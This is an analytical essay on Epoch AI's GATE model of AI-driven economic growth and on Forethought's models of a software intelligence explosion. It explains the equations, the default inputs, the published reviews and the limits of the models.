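GATE's default requirement is slightly higher, at 10^36.5. The model defines the gap as a fraction of the distance, in powers of ten, between that requirement and the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 operations. The default fraction is 55 per cent, or about six powers of ten. It reflects Epoch AI's guess that automation will pick up after another decade of growth in compute, which it put at five powers of ten. At the recent rate of twelvefold growth a year, though, compute would grow that much in less than five years.

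Doing a task also takes runtime compute. The number of digital workers on a task is the runtime compute that the planner gives it, divided by the amount needed to match one person for a year:

compute per digital worker per year = 10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, C_i / C_T)^2

The index i ranks tasks by difficulty from 0 to 1, C_i is the training compute that task i requires, and C_T is the size of the training run so far. The easiest task needs 10^15 operations a year, a figure taken from an early program that recognised handwritten digits. The hardest needs 10^24, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain raised by one to two powers of ten on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. At 2025 prices, a digital worker on the hardest task would need about $1 million worth of chips, compared with $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 calculation.

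The last factor in the formula is a penalty for a training run that is too small for the task. At the default settings, after a training run of 10^34 operations, AI with the maximum runtime can do every task, but a digital worker on the hardest one needs 10^29 operations a year. That is ten times as much as the authors estimate was available to run all the world's AI at the start of 2025. If the planner makes the training run ten times larger, the number of operations the worker needs falls a hundredfold.

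Training is paid for once and makes many later digital workers cheaper, but each worker still has its own inference cost. Compute used for training can't run digital workers at the same time, so the planner must weigh more output now against cheaper automation later.

### From tasks to output

Digital workers can do only automated tasks, while people can do any task. Within an automated task the two are interchangeable, so the model adds them together. It then combines all tasks into one quantity, effective labour, and combines that with capital to get output:

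effective labour = (average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × K^0.35

The default value of ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the others. If AI can do 55 per cent of tasks, digital workers are unlimited and people move freely to the remaining tasks, effective labour is about 7.6 times its level without automation. With capital fixed, output is about 3.7 times as large. These limits rise steeply as fewer tasks remain for people, and disappear when AI can do every task.

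Epoch AI chose ρ, which represents how easily one task can replace another, from a range in a meta-analysis of studies of the US economy. Those studies instead measured how easily capital replaces labour, and economists disagree widely about the right value.

Total factor productivity (A) stays constant in GATE, so all growth comes from more capital and more workers, human or digital. Once AI can do every task, investment can keep increasing both until chips reach physical limits, and the economy tends towards a constant growth rate. GATE adds the path to full automation to Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth without new ideas.

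Users can also include a fixed input such as land or natural resources. Its exponent is 0 by default and can go up to 0.3. At 0.1, doubling both capital and effective labour would raise output by 87 per cent instead of 100.

Ordinary capital wears out at 6.5 per cent a year and has milder adjustment costs than chips. The GATE paper says that if the planner spent as much in a year as the entire capital stock is worth, adjustment costs would consume about 70 per cent of the money. But its equation implies that they would consume only about 27 per cent, and the other 73 per cent would become capital.

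### What the planner wants and how the computer solves it

The planner chooses a path for the whole economy that makes the following sum, taken over all future years t, as large as possible:

sum of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

c is consumption per person and g is population growth, 0.25 per cent a year. β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5 per cent a year, so satisfaction next year counts for about 95 per cent of the same satisfaction now. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to them by nearly two thirds. A planner who foresees a much richer future thus has a reason to consume more today, while high returns on AI investment are a reason to wait.

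Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides effective compute between training and automated tasks, and people between tasks. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance that full automation is possible and exactly how much compute it takes. Epoch AI explains that investment at the start of a simulation can differ a lot from today's because the planner doesn't have to follow what investors are actually doing.

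No formula gives the best path, so a computer searches for it with gradient descent, which is also used to train AI models. The computer starts with a guess, works out which small changes would increase the planner's total, makes them, and repeats until further changes no longer help. The model moves in one-year steps. For each year, the program chooses four numbers that divide output five ways and one that divides compute between training and inference. These five are enough because they determine the best division of runtime compute and people among tasks. To simulate 80 years, the program optimises over 160, so it chooses 800 numbers in all. It includes the extra years because a planner who expected the world to end in year 80 would stop investing shortly before then.

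A search of this kind can settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. To guard against this, the program also solves a simpler version of the problem with fewer choices. If that version gives a higher total, the full solution must be wrong. The program also solves the problem with a different formula for satisfaction at very high levels of consumption, where the usual formula becomes too flat for the search to work well. Epoch AI still warns of errors at some settings, and advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result persists.

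### Three optional settings

In the standard version, the planner is more confident than real investors would be, receives all the benefits of research, and can move workers anywhere. Users can change each of these assumptions.

**Investor uncertainty.** The planner considers several paths of automation that are identical at first, but on some of them AI stalls before it can do every task. Suppose the planner assigns a 50 per cent chance to AI stalling at half of all tasks, 30 per cent to a stall at four fifths, and 20 per cent to full automation. When AI passes the halfway mark, the planner rules out the first possibility, and under the rule in *GATE* the chances of the other two rise to 60 and 40 per cent. Epoch AI's documentation gets 55 and 45 for the same example because it splits the ruled-out 50 points equally between the two remaining possibilities.

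Uncertainty makes the planner invest less and later. But the path that actually occurs is always the most optimistic one the planner considers, so this setting can represent investors who are too pessimistic but not investors who are too optimistic.

When a company discovers a better algorithm, others soon copy it, so its investors don't capture all the benefits and it has less reason to do research than would be best for society. GATE represents this with a "wedge", set to 8 by default, that makes the model's planner underestimate what research achieves. The planner makes one plan for the whole period and sticks to it even as research turns out better than expected.

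The strength of this effect depends on how one reads the equations. The GATE paper describes the planner as underestimating the returns eightfold, but also as treating each research budget as if it were an eighth of its size. Because λ is only 0.14, the second reading would lower the expected growth rate by only about a quarter. According to the paper, the simulated economy still gets the full benefit of the research, whereas Epoch AI's documentation describes the wedge as reducing the real benefits too.

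In the version with no reallocation of workers, everyone stays in the task they started with. In the earlier example, where AI can do 55 per cent of tasks, unlimited digital workers would raise effective labour about 3.4 times instead of 7.6, because nobody moves to the tasks AI can't do. Neither full reallocation nor none is realistic, and the authors intended the two to bracket the truth. The model has no setting for people who retrain slowly or spend time unemployed.

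### The default values

The appendix to *GATE* gives two different defaults for several inputs, including the software ceiling, the FLOP gap and spending on software research. The table uses the defaults in Epoch AI's documentation, all of which users can change.

| Input | Default | Where the authors got it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 10^36.5 operations (range 10^33 to 10^41) | Cotra's Bio Anchors report |
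| FLOP gap | 55 per cent of the distance to the requirement, about 6 powers of ten | A guess from trends in compute and studies of what AI could automate |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10 per cent | Computing's share of world output, and a study of automation from 1987 to 2017 |
| Largest training run at the start | 5 × 10^25 operations | An estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Compute for running AI at the start | 10^28 operations a year | Estimates of the world's AI chips, cut tenfold |
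| Spending on chips at the start | $200 billion a year | Large AI companies' spending in 2024 |
| Spending on hardware research at the start | $100 billion a year | Research budgets of Intel, Nvidia and other chip companies |
| Spending on software research at the start | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |
| Growth of hardware efficiency at the start | 27.5 per cent a year | The trend in computing power per dollar |
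| Growth of software efficiency at the start | 70 per cent a year | Progress in image and language models, taken at the slow end |
| Wear of chips | 30 per cent a year | Failures in the Titan supercomputer |
| ρ, substitution between tasks | −0.65 (range −5 to −0.2) | A summary of studies of capital and labour |
| Exponent on capital | 0.35 | Estimates of capital's share of income |
| Discount rate | 5 per cent a year | Rates that rich countries use to assess public projects |
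| η, loss of value from extra consumption | 1.45 | A summary of 2,735 estimates of how households spread consumption over time |
| World output and labour force | $110 trillion and 3.6 billion people | World Bank figures |

The economic inputs mostly come from large bodies of earlier research. The AI inputs have much weaker support. Epoch AI says the most important of them are the compute requirement, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. The compute requirement ranges over eight orders of magnitude. The figure for software research is based on a modest average salary and leaves out all other spending, including the chips that researchers use for experiments.

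### What the authors left out

GATE has no technical progress outside AI. Digital workers can make more of everything, but they cannot discover a new drug or a better way to run a factory, even though much academic work on AI and growth is about such discoveries. The authors think the omission may make their results too conservative. They left out this progress partly because, if AI raised productivity in general, output would go to infinity at a finite date under many settings, and the planner's sum would no longer have a sensible maximum.

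The list of tasks is also fixed. People have historically moved into new kinds of work as machines took over old ones, and some economists expect this to continue, but GATE does not let new tasks appear. Tasks differ only in how much compute they take. GATE does not separate physical work from cognitive work because its developers lacked good data on the value of physical tasks and on how robots would perform them. The model therefore assumes that automating roof repair takes chips but no robot. This makes physical work look cheaper to automate than it probably is, though users can partly correct for this by raising the compute requirement.

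Because a single planner decides everything, GATE has no competing companies, no wages and no interest rates. It therefore cannot represent an AI company with few rivals holding back a product to keep its price high, or rushing one out to beat a competitor. The lack of prices also makes the model harder to test. Interest rates reflect what investors expect, so a model that predicted them could be checked against financial markets years before full automation. The GATE paper lists a version with markets among the priorities for later work.

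GATE also leaves out training data, which its developers concede could make its dates for automation too early. Companies may run out of public text to train on, and data for physical work is expensive to collect. GATE accounts for limits on electricity and chipmaking capacity only by making faster expansion more expensive.

Reducing all algorithmic progress to one number also hides the difference between methods that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and methods that make new abilities possible. It also ignores that some training steps must happen one after another, however many chips are available. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. At GATE's default settings, full automation takes a training run of at least 10^34 effective operations, even with the maximum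 use of inference. If software has reached its ceiling by then, that is still 10^30 actual operations, which is within that range.

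## What GATE predicted and how reviewers judged it

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027, two years after the simulation begins. At the recent average of about 3 per cent a year, the same increase takes seven years. Potlogea and Ho report that growth exceeds 20 per cent a year once AI can do about 30 per cent of tasks. It exceeds 30 per cent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, once AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent.

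Potlogea and Ho then turned on all three optional settings together. They set the research wedge to 10, gave investors a 50 per cent chance that automation would stall at 30 per cent of tasks, and kept every worker in their original task. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth became explosive around full automation.

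### Why growth comes so early

The production function explains part of this result, because it makes growth at any given level of automation depend heavily on how fast automation is advancing. If digital workers are unlimited, people move freely between tasks and capital stays fixed, raising the automated share from 10 to 30 per cent multiplies output by about 1.5 with GATE's default values. Growth averages about 23 per cent a year if that increase in automation takes two years, but only about 4 per cent if it takes ten.

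Automation is fast in GATE partly because one planner controls all the world's chips. At the default values, the largest training run before the simulation used 5 × 10^25 operations, while the chips available for running AI could perform 10^28 a year, 200 times as many. If the planner used all these chips for a single year-long training run, then ran the resulting AI for the maximum time, its capability would reach about 3 × 10^30 operations, roughly the threshold at which the automated share starts to rise. In reality, rival companies own these chips and use many of them to serve customers.

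### The planner's $25 trillion

The planner also invests far more than anyone does today. In the post that launched *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that the default planner immediately gives 20 per cent of world output, "nearly $20T/year", to AI development. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. The figures differ mainly because the share rose, since 20 per cent of a $105 trillion world output would be $21 trillion and 24 per cent would be $25 trillion. Neither post explains the higher share, though a change in the default inputs between the two runs could account for it.

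Actual spending is much lower than the $25 trillion GATE's planner would spend. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025, about a sixtieth of the planner's figure. The $725 billion planned for 2026 is about a thirty-fifth. These totals leave out other companies and include some spending unrelated to AI. If spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, as the 2026 plans imply, it would reach $25 trillion in about 2032. There is also no sign yet of the growth that this spending produces in GATE. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) still described AI's economic impact as "muted".

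Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's choice by the potential payoff. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated production would capture much of that, so even very large spending can pay for itself if it brings full automation forward.

GATE makes rapid expansion extremely expensive, so much of the $25 trillion would buy very few chips. Suppose the planner starts with enough chips for 10^29 operations a year, worth about $100 billion at normal prices, and spends all $25 trillion on more. Under GATE's formula for adjustment costs, the planner would get only about $280 billion worth of chips, paying about 90 times the normal price. The four companies spent more than $280 billion in 2025, though partly on buildings and other equipment, and they paid nowhere near 90 times the normal price. Either GATE's starting stock is too small or its adjustment costs rise too steeply.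 The comparison in dollars therefore exaggerates how many more chips GATE's planner would buy than real companies do.

The optional settings narrow the gap only a little. Adding the research wedge barely changes predicted investment in 2025. Also adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15 per cent of world output, which is still some $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons for the gap, including fear of future regulation or heavy taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and investors' tendency to follow one another. They also acknowledge that investors may see flaws in GATE that its developers don't, and say they cannot identify the main cause.

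They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. They seem to trust the model too much. Even when GATE includes uncertainty, its planner is unsure only whether automation will stall at a certain share of tasks, and still knows exactly how much compute each step before the stall requires. A real investor who doesn't know whether full automation needs 10^33 or 10^41 operations, the two ends of Epoch AI's own range, has good reason to spend much less.

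### Rejecting the number and keeping the lesson

Potlogea and Ho call 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". In the launch post, Epoch AI had already called the planner's investment unrealistic and recommended reading the results as a qualitative description of how AI might change the economy. Potlogea and Ho still write that they now expect explosive growth in a wider range of circumstances than before, because the tasks left to people in the model held growth back less than they had expected. They consider it overconfident to put the chance that growth above 30 per cent a year will be possible by the end of the century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent.

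There is a reasonable case for treating the model this way, because a model can get dates wrong and still describe the process correctly. If companies started automating ten years later than GATE's planner does but then moved just as fast, growth would come later and be just as high. Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding constraints until the numbers look sensible would make the model produce the result its developers wanted.

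But the things that make the 2027 figure implausible would probably also slow everything that follows. At every stage of automation, it takes time for companies to reorganise, manufacturers to build robots, and investors to find the money. If moving from 10 to 30 per cent of tasks takes ten years instead of two, the growth surge at 30 per cent mostly disappears. The claim that output would eventually be about one and a half times as large still holds, but it follows from the assumed elasticity of substitution and an unlimited supply of digital workers, without any simulation.

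The tests with the optional settings are also weaker than they look. Full automation still arrives in each of them, because Epoch AI built the uncertainty setting so that the true path always reaches it. The tests therefore show only whether growth speeds up on the way to full automation. In 2026, Epoch AI described GATE as having more than forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method, with optional settings that can make simulations especially unstable. The runs that Potlogea and Ho use to show that their result is robust are thus among the hardest to compute reliably.

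*GATE* also leaves out laws and customs that would slow the use of AI. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a commentary on the launch, objects that people should be asking what to expect if AI does not take off, and that these frictions matter most for that question. *GATE* acknowledges this omission and gives the example of rules that could prevent the automation of lawyers and judges.

GATE is most useful for identifying where people disagree. Someone who expects ordinary growth must reject at least one of its assumptions, such as that compute is enough to automate every task or that digital workers can replace people one for one. The model does not show which side is right, and the reviewers disagreed about which assumptions to reject.

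### Ben Golub's review

Epoch AI asked outsiders to review the paper and published their comments. The economist Ben Golub, the most favourable reviewer, recommended publication and thought the paper could appear in a general economics journal or a leading macroeconomics journal.

Golub particularly liked that GATE applies better algorithms to every installed chip but hardware gains only to new ones. He knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction and thought it mattered a lot for investment. He also praised the model for taking seriously both physical limits and the tasks left to people, an attitude he found rare among technology leaders.

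Golub's one outright disagreement was over the idea that an economy can accumulate labour. Because a company can start or stop a digital worker at any moment, he argued that an economy instead accumulates the algorithms and specialised equipment that make digital workers possible. He thought macroeconomists would find this a more natural description. In the published paper, Epoch AI calls "labour accumulation" a metaphor that keeps the equations simple and draws attention to what the developers think is new about AI, that it could eventually replace people in every task. They expect other formulations to give similar predictions.

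Golub's next criticism probably matters more for the results than the choice of words. It concerns ρ, which sets how easily one task can replace another and which GATE keeps constant. Golub pointed to work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025) in which the relationship between people and AI changes as AI improves. An AI that does routine work can make an experienced professional more valuable, whereas a better one might supervise or replace that professional. He thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. This is a serious objection because Epoch AI asks readers to trust the qualitative patterns more than the numbers.

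Golub accepted the social planner as a starting point. With complete markets, and apart from the side effects of research, a competitive economy would make the same choices as the planner. But he wanted the model to include "wedges", which are taxes, subsidies or other distortions that push investment away from the planner's choice. The released model has a wedge for research, which Epoch AI suggests using to represent subsidies or taxes on AI research. Golub also questioned whether companies do too little AI research. They don't bear all of the harm AI might cause, so slower development could be better for society.

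Golub found the trade-off between training and inference hard to follow. GATE assumes that a larger training run makes difficult tasks cheaper to perform, yet AI companies usually charge the most per word for their largest models. Both can be true if a larger model needs fewer words or fewer attempts to finish a task, and Golub asked the developers to explain this. He also wanted a small version of the model that isolated one idea, in the style of Charles Jones's papers, because the paper had not given him a simple explanation he could pass on to a colleague.

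### Benzell and Fradkin on the 2027 forecast

The economists Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin of Boston University discussed GATE on their podcast, Justified Posteriors, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Before the discussion, both put the probability that world output would grow by more than 20 per cent in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Afterwards, Fradkin raised his estimate by a "tiny bit". Benzell stayed at one in a thousand and said that thinking the scenario through had, if anything, made him more doubtful.

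Benzell considered a case in which AI able to do all non-physical work appeared the next day and companies could automate about a quarter of all work without new equipment. Even if they automated that whole quarter by 2027, he did not expect 20 per cent growth unless official statistics captured large improvements in the quality of digital services, which they do badly. In GATE's production function, by contrast, automating a quarter of all tasks raises output by about 60 per cent if digital workers are unlimited and people can change tasks freely. Benzell used an approach associated with the economist Daron Acemoglu, which adds up the costs saved on automated tasks. The dispute is therefore about how much automation raises output as well as when it will happen.

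Both economists objected that the curve linking compute to automation was arbitrary. They described it as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, steepens and then levels off, but the sloping part of the function in *GATE* is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The difference matters most for the last tasks to be automated. On a sigmoid, each tenfold increase in compute automates fewer tasks as full automation approaches, so the final few per cent take a very long time, whereas in GATE each tenfold increase adds the same share until every task is automated. Benzell also took the FLOP gap to set the position of the steepest part of the curve, but it sets the width of the sloping section, as Fradkin described. The two economists' broader complaint still stands. Epoch AI chose the straight line for its simplicity and notes that any other function could replace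 it.

When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap on the website from 55 to 40 per cent of the distance to full automation, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He distrusted results that depended on a number nobody knows. Benzell had the opposite complaint, that no permitted setting removed the takeoff. Even with the most pessimistic values the site allowed, the world economy grew by 10 per cent in 2030. Benzell's complaint does more damage to Epoch AI's claim that the results are robust, because a model that cannot produce ordinary growth is not evidence that such growth is unlikely.

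Benzell also objected that GATE uses a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, even ones as different as trimming hedges and driving buses. He expected most pairs to be fairly easy to substitute and a minority to be nearly impossible, with that minority holding back growth. He advised users to choose a value of ρ that makes tasks harder to substitute. He also thought land and energy should become a tighter constraint as everything else becomes plentiful, but GATE can include them only with a fixed weight in production.

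Benzell had also told Tamay Besiroglu, one of GATE's developers, a year earlier that the model should let users choose how much the world saves. In GATE, saving depends on the planner's preferences. Benzell thought real saving would depend more on government deficits and on who receives the income, since full automation would move nearly all income from workers to owners of capital. Letting users set the saving rate would make those possibilities easier to explore, but it would remove the feature that most distinguishes GATE from Davidson's model, in which investment follows a rule.

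Benzell began with a 90 per cent probability that a model like GATE would help people plan for different scenarios. He ended by calling it valuable as an intellectual contribution but "not quite a practical tool yet", and wanted it to include settings for regulation and government budgets. Fradkin thought it was more useful for helping technologists and economists talk to each other than for planning, because its assumptions are clear enough for each side to argue with the other. He also said its treatment of digital workers was the most sophisticated he had seen.

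### Ryan Greenblatt's criticism from the other side

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought GATE's predictions were far too conservative. He spent about three hours on his review and skimmed parts of the paper. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how companies invest AI revenue in chip factories. But the most aggressive preset on the website, the 95th-percentile scenario, produced results much less dramatic than the takeoff he considered most likely.

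Greenblatt's main criticism was that the model in effect ignores AI that is better or faster than people. Such AI might make research much more productive, or find quicker ways to build chip factories. GATE's equations support his point about research. The input to AI research is money, with an exponent of only 0.14, so digital workers do not become researchers. AI can speed up its own development only by making the world richer or by changing how much the planner chooses to spend. Greenblatt also noted that the model sets aside no compute for research experiments, which he believed used more compute at the time than either training or useful inference.

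Potlogea and Ho accept much of this in their essay. They write that a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips, is not possible in GATE. In the model, software efficiency could rise by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 per cent.

They then use the disagreement among critics to support a moderate position. Sceptics say that GATE leaves out robots, market power and the slow spread of technology, while some AI researchers say that it leaves out self-improving AI and progress in other technologies. But these omissions need not cancel out, because they affect different periods. Slow adoption and the need for robots would hold growth back mainly before full automation. Self-improving AI could bring full automation sooner, and new technologies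 could raise growth long afterwards. GATE could therefore predict growth that is too fast in the 2020s and too slow later, so criticism from both sides isn't evidence that its results are close to the truth.

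## Forethought's models of AI that improves its own software

GATE nearly rules out rapid self-improvement because its research input is money. Forethought's researchers instead assume that AI already does all the work of AI researchers, hold the stock of chips fixed, and calculate how fast software alone could improve.

Software here means everything that makes an AI system better without more computing power, including training algorithms, synthetic data and ways of getting better answers from a finished model. AI already contributes a little to improving software. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the training time of large language models by 1 per cent. If AI did all the work of improving software, and each improvement helped it find the next one sooner, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

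Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, distinguish an initial jump in the speed of progress from continued acceleration. The jump would come soon after AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, because a company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software would provide more and better researchers, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last, so progress would keep accelerating only if the first effect outweighed the second.

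### When the loop accelerates

The model applies semi-endogenous growth theory to a single product. S is the efficiency of AI software and R is research input:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

As in GATE, φ stands for the rising difficulty of improvements and λ for the response to research. λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The difference from GATE is that R is research labour, and AI supplies it. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

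growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − φ)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than φ, that is, if r = λ/φ exceeds 1. If r is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, so r is 1.2. The growth rate is then proportional to S^0.1, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the previous one. After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times as efficient, the doubling time has halved. If the first doubling took a month, the first ten would take about seven and a half months, and S in the equation would reach infinity after about fifteen. If λ were 0.4 instead, r would be 0.8, each doubling would take 7 per cent longer than the last, and the first ten would take about fourteen months.

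Software can't improve without limit, so r has to fall below 1 at some point. Eth and Davidson attribute this limit to the finite speed of signals in a chip and the finite number of different algorithms that fixed hardware can run. They suspect the limit is far above the level of the first fully automated researchers. Humans were the first species clever enough to do science, which gives no reason to think they are near the maximum. The first automated researchers will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain performs while a person grows up, which leaves room for AI to learn more efficiently.

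### How forecasters estimate r

Nobody has observed AI doing all AI research, so estimates of r come from research by people. If research input has grown steadily for long enough, the formula implies that r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

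Most of the evidence on r comes from Epoch AI, whose *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced techniques for estimating it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists the results for four fields.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (computation needed to train to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet) | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
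| Linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| General problem solvers | 3.5 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and only image recognition involves training neural networks. GATE and Davidson's 2023 model both use 1.25, so the forecasting groups have mostly used values slightly above that threshold.

The measure of research effort is the weakest part of these estimates. Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers in a field, but those researchers also had more computing power every year, which must account for some of the progress. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on Epoch AI's estimates, has objected that software progress has tracked hardware growth. When researchers and chips increase together, it is hard to tell from the data which caused the improvement.

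Whether software progress is predicted to accelerate can depend on how much past progress is attributed to research labour and how much to computing power. Suppose that software improves 3.5-fold a year while research labour grows 1.6-fold and research computing power fourfold. If all the progress is attributed to labour, r is about 2.7. If computing power accounts for 40 per cent of the response to research inputs, doubling both inputs produces about 1.5 doublings of software. But chips stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so only labour's 60 per cent counts, and r is about 0.9. If computing power's share is two thirds, r is about 0.4. The same history can therefore imply anything from strong acceleration to rapid slowing.

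The estimates also have a problem that affects the result in the opposite direction. They count only efficiency gains, meaning the same performance with less computation. Better algorithms also let AI do things it could not do before, and Forethought thinks that including these gains raises r significantly. How much to add is a matter of judgement, since there is no obvious common unit for efficiency gains and new abilities.

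After adjusting for both problems, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is currently between 0.5 and 2. In a later paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the one before at the bottom of that range, and about three quarters as long at the top.

### How much progress in a year

Even if r is above 1, an explosion may be small or slow, because progress could accelerate from a slow start or reach a limit after a few months. Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore simulated the process many times in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drawing three inputs at random from wide ranges.

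| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 times |
| r at that moment | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance from there to the limits of software | 6 to 16 powers of ten of efficiency |

In their model, r falls as software approaches its limit, so if r starts above 1, growth speeds up at first, then slows and stops. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, counting gains from both chips and software.

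A rough calculation shows where these figures come from. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. Software's recent doubling time is about eight months, so an eightfold initial speed-up cuts the first doubling to one month. With the values of λ and φ in the earlier example, ten doublings then take seven and a half months, well under a year. Ten years of progress would be 33 doublings, which would take just over thirteen months even if software never approached its limit.

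The 60 per cent figure depends as much on the initial speed-up as on acceleration. With r at 0.8, an eightfold speed-up misses the target by about two months, but a 32-fold speed-up reaches it in three and a half months even though progress slows throughout. Showing that r is below 1 would therefore not rule out a burst of this size. The initial speed-up is a guess about how much more a company would achieve with a vast number of automated researchers and the same chips, and no company has been in that position.

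The estimated distance to the limit has the weakest support. Davidson interviewed people about how software might become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the answers. He has since agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. A wider range would also include closer limits, but those matter less to the 60 per cent figure, because even the nearest limit in the simulation is twice as far away as three years of progress would reach.

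### Adding chips to the loop

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Forethought distinguishes a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips and better chipmaking equipment, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. It gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own, assuming people do not deliberately slow it down.

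| Feedback loop | Probability by itself | Probability combined with the loops above |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 per cent | – |
| Chip technology | 65 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Chip production | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |

Forethought's estimate of r for chip technology starts from the value of about 5 that Davidson estimated for hardware in 2023. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the research input, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers r to perhaps 4 because easy improvements run out over time, and cuts it further because some experts think current chip designs are near their physical limits. The result is still well above 1. Several of the steps are guesses, but their combined error would have to be a factor of three or four to bring r below 1.

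In the production loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so r starts at about 1. Better robot technology raises r, while scarcer raw materials lower it. Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. Erdil and Besiroglu made the same argument about returns to scale for the whole economy, and both versions are equally sensitive to returns slightly below constant.

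To combine loops, Forethought adds up their values of r. Software with an r of 0.6 and chip technology with an r of 0.6 would each fade out alone but would accelerate together. The combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the values of r probably rise and fall together. For example, if extra intelligence does little for research, all three loops are weak. Forethought gives a 75 per cent chance that the first two loops combined pass the threshold. If they were independent, at least one would pass it alone about 82 per cent of the time, before counting cases where only the sum does.

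These are probabilities that growth accelerates, and an accelerating loop can still be slow. Each turn of the production loop requires building factories, so the most likely form of acceleration also has the longest delays. Forethought presents the estimates in a rough research note for discussion. The mathematics comes from Houlden and the economist Basil Halperin, and later work with other economists extended this kind of analysis to the output of the whole economy.

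### The ceiling set by computing power

The software model assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and large tests use a lot of chips. If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold, most of them could be left waiting to run tests. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' labour in AI research, called the research elasticity. There is a similar dispute about how easily one kind of work can replace another in the wider economy, but the evidence is different.

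With equal weights on both inputs, research input is

(0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If both start at 1, research input is also 1. When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, and research input approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 means a ρ of −1, so unlimited labour can at most double research input. An elasticity of about 0.83 means a ρ of −0.2, and the ceiling is 2^5, or 32.

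| Research elasticity | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Software progress rises less than proportionally with research input. With λ at 0.6, doubling the input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and multiplying it by 32 makes progress eight times as fast. Progress then slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research input cannot rise further. With φ at 0.5, progress would fall back to its original pace once software had become 64 times as efficient, which is six doublings, compared with the ten needed for three years of progress.

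Raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds also lowers the ceiling, from 32 to about 8 at an elasticity of 0.83.

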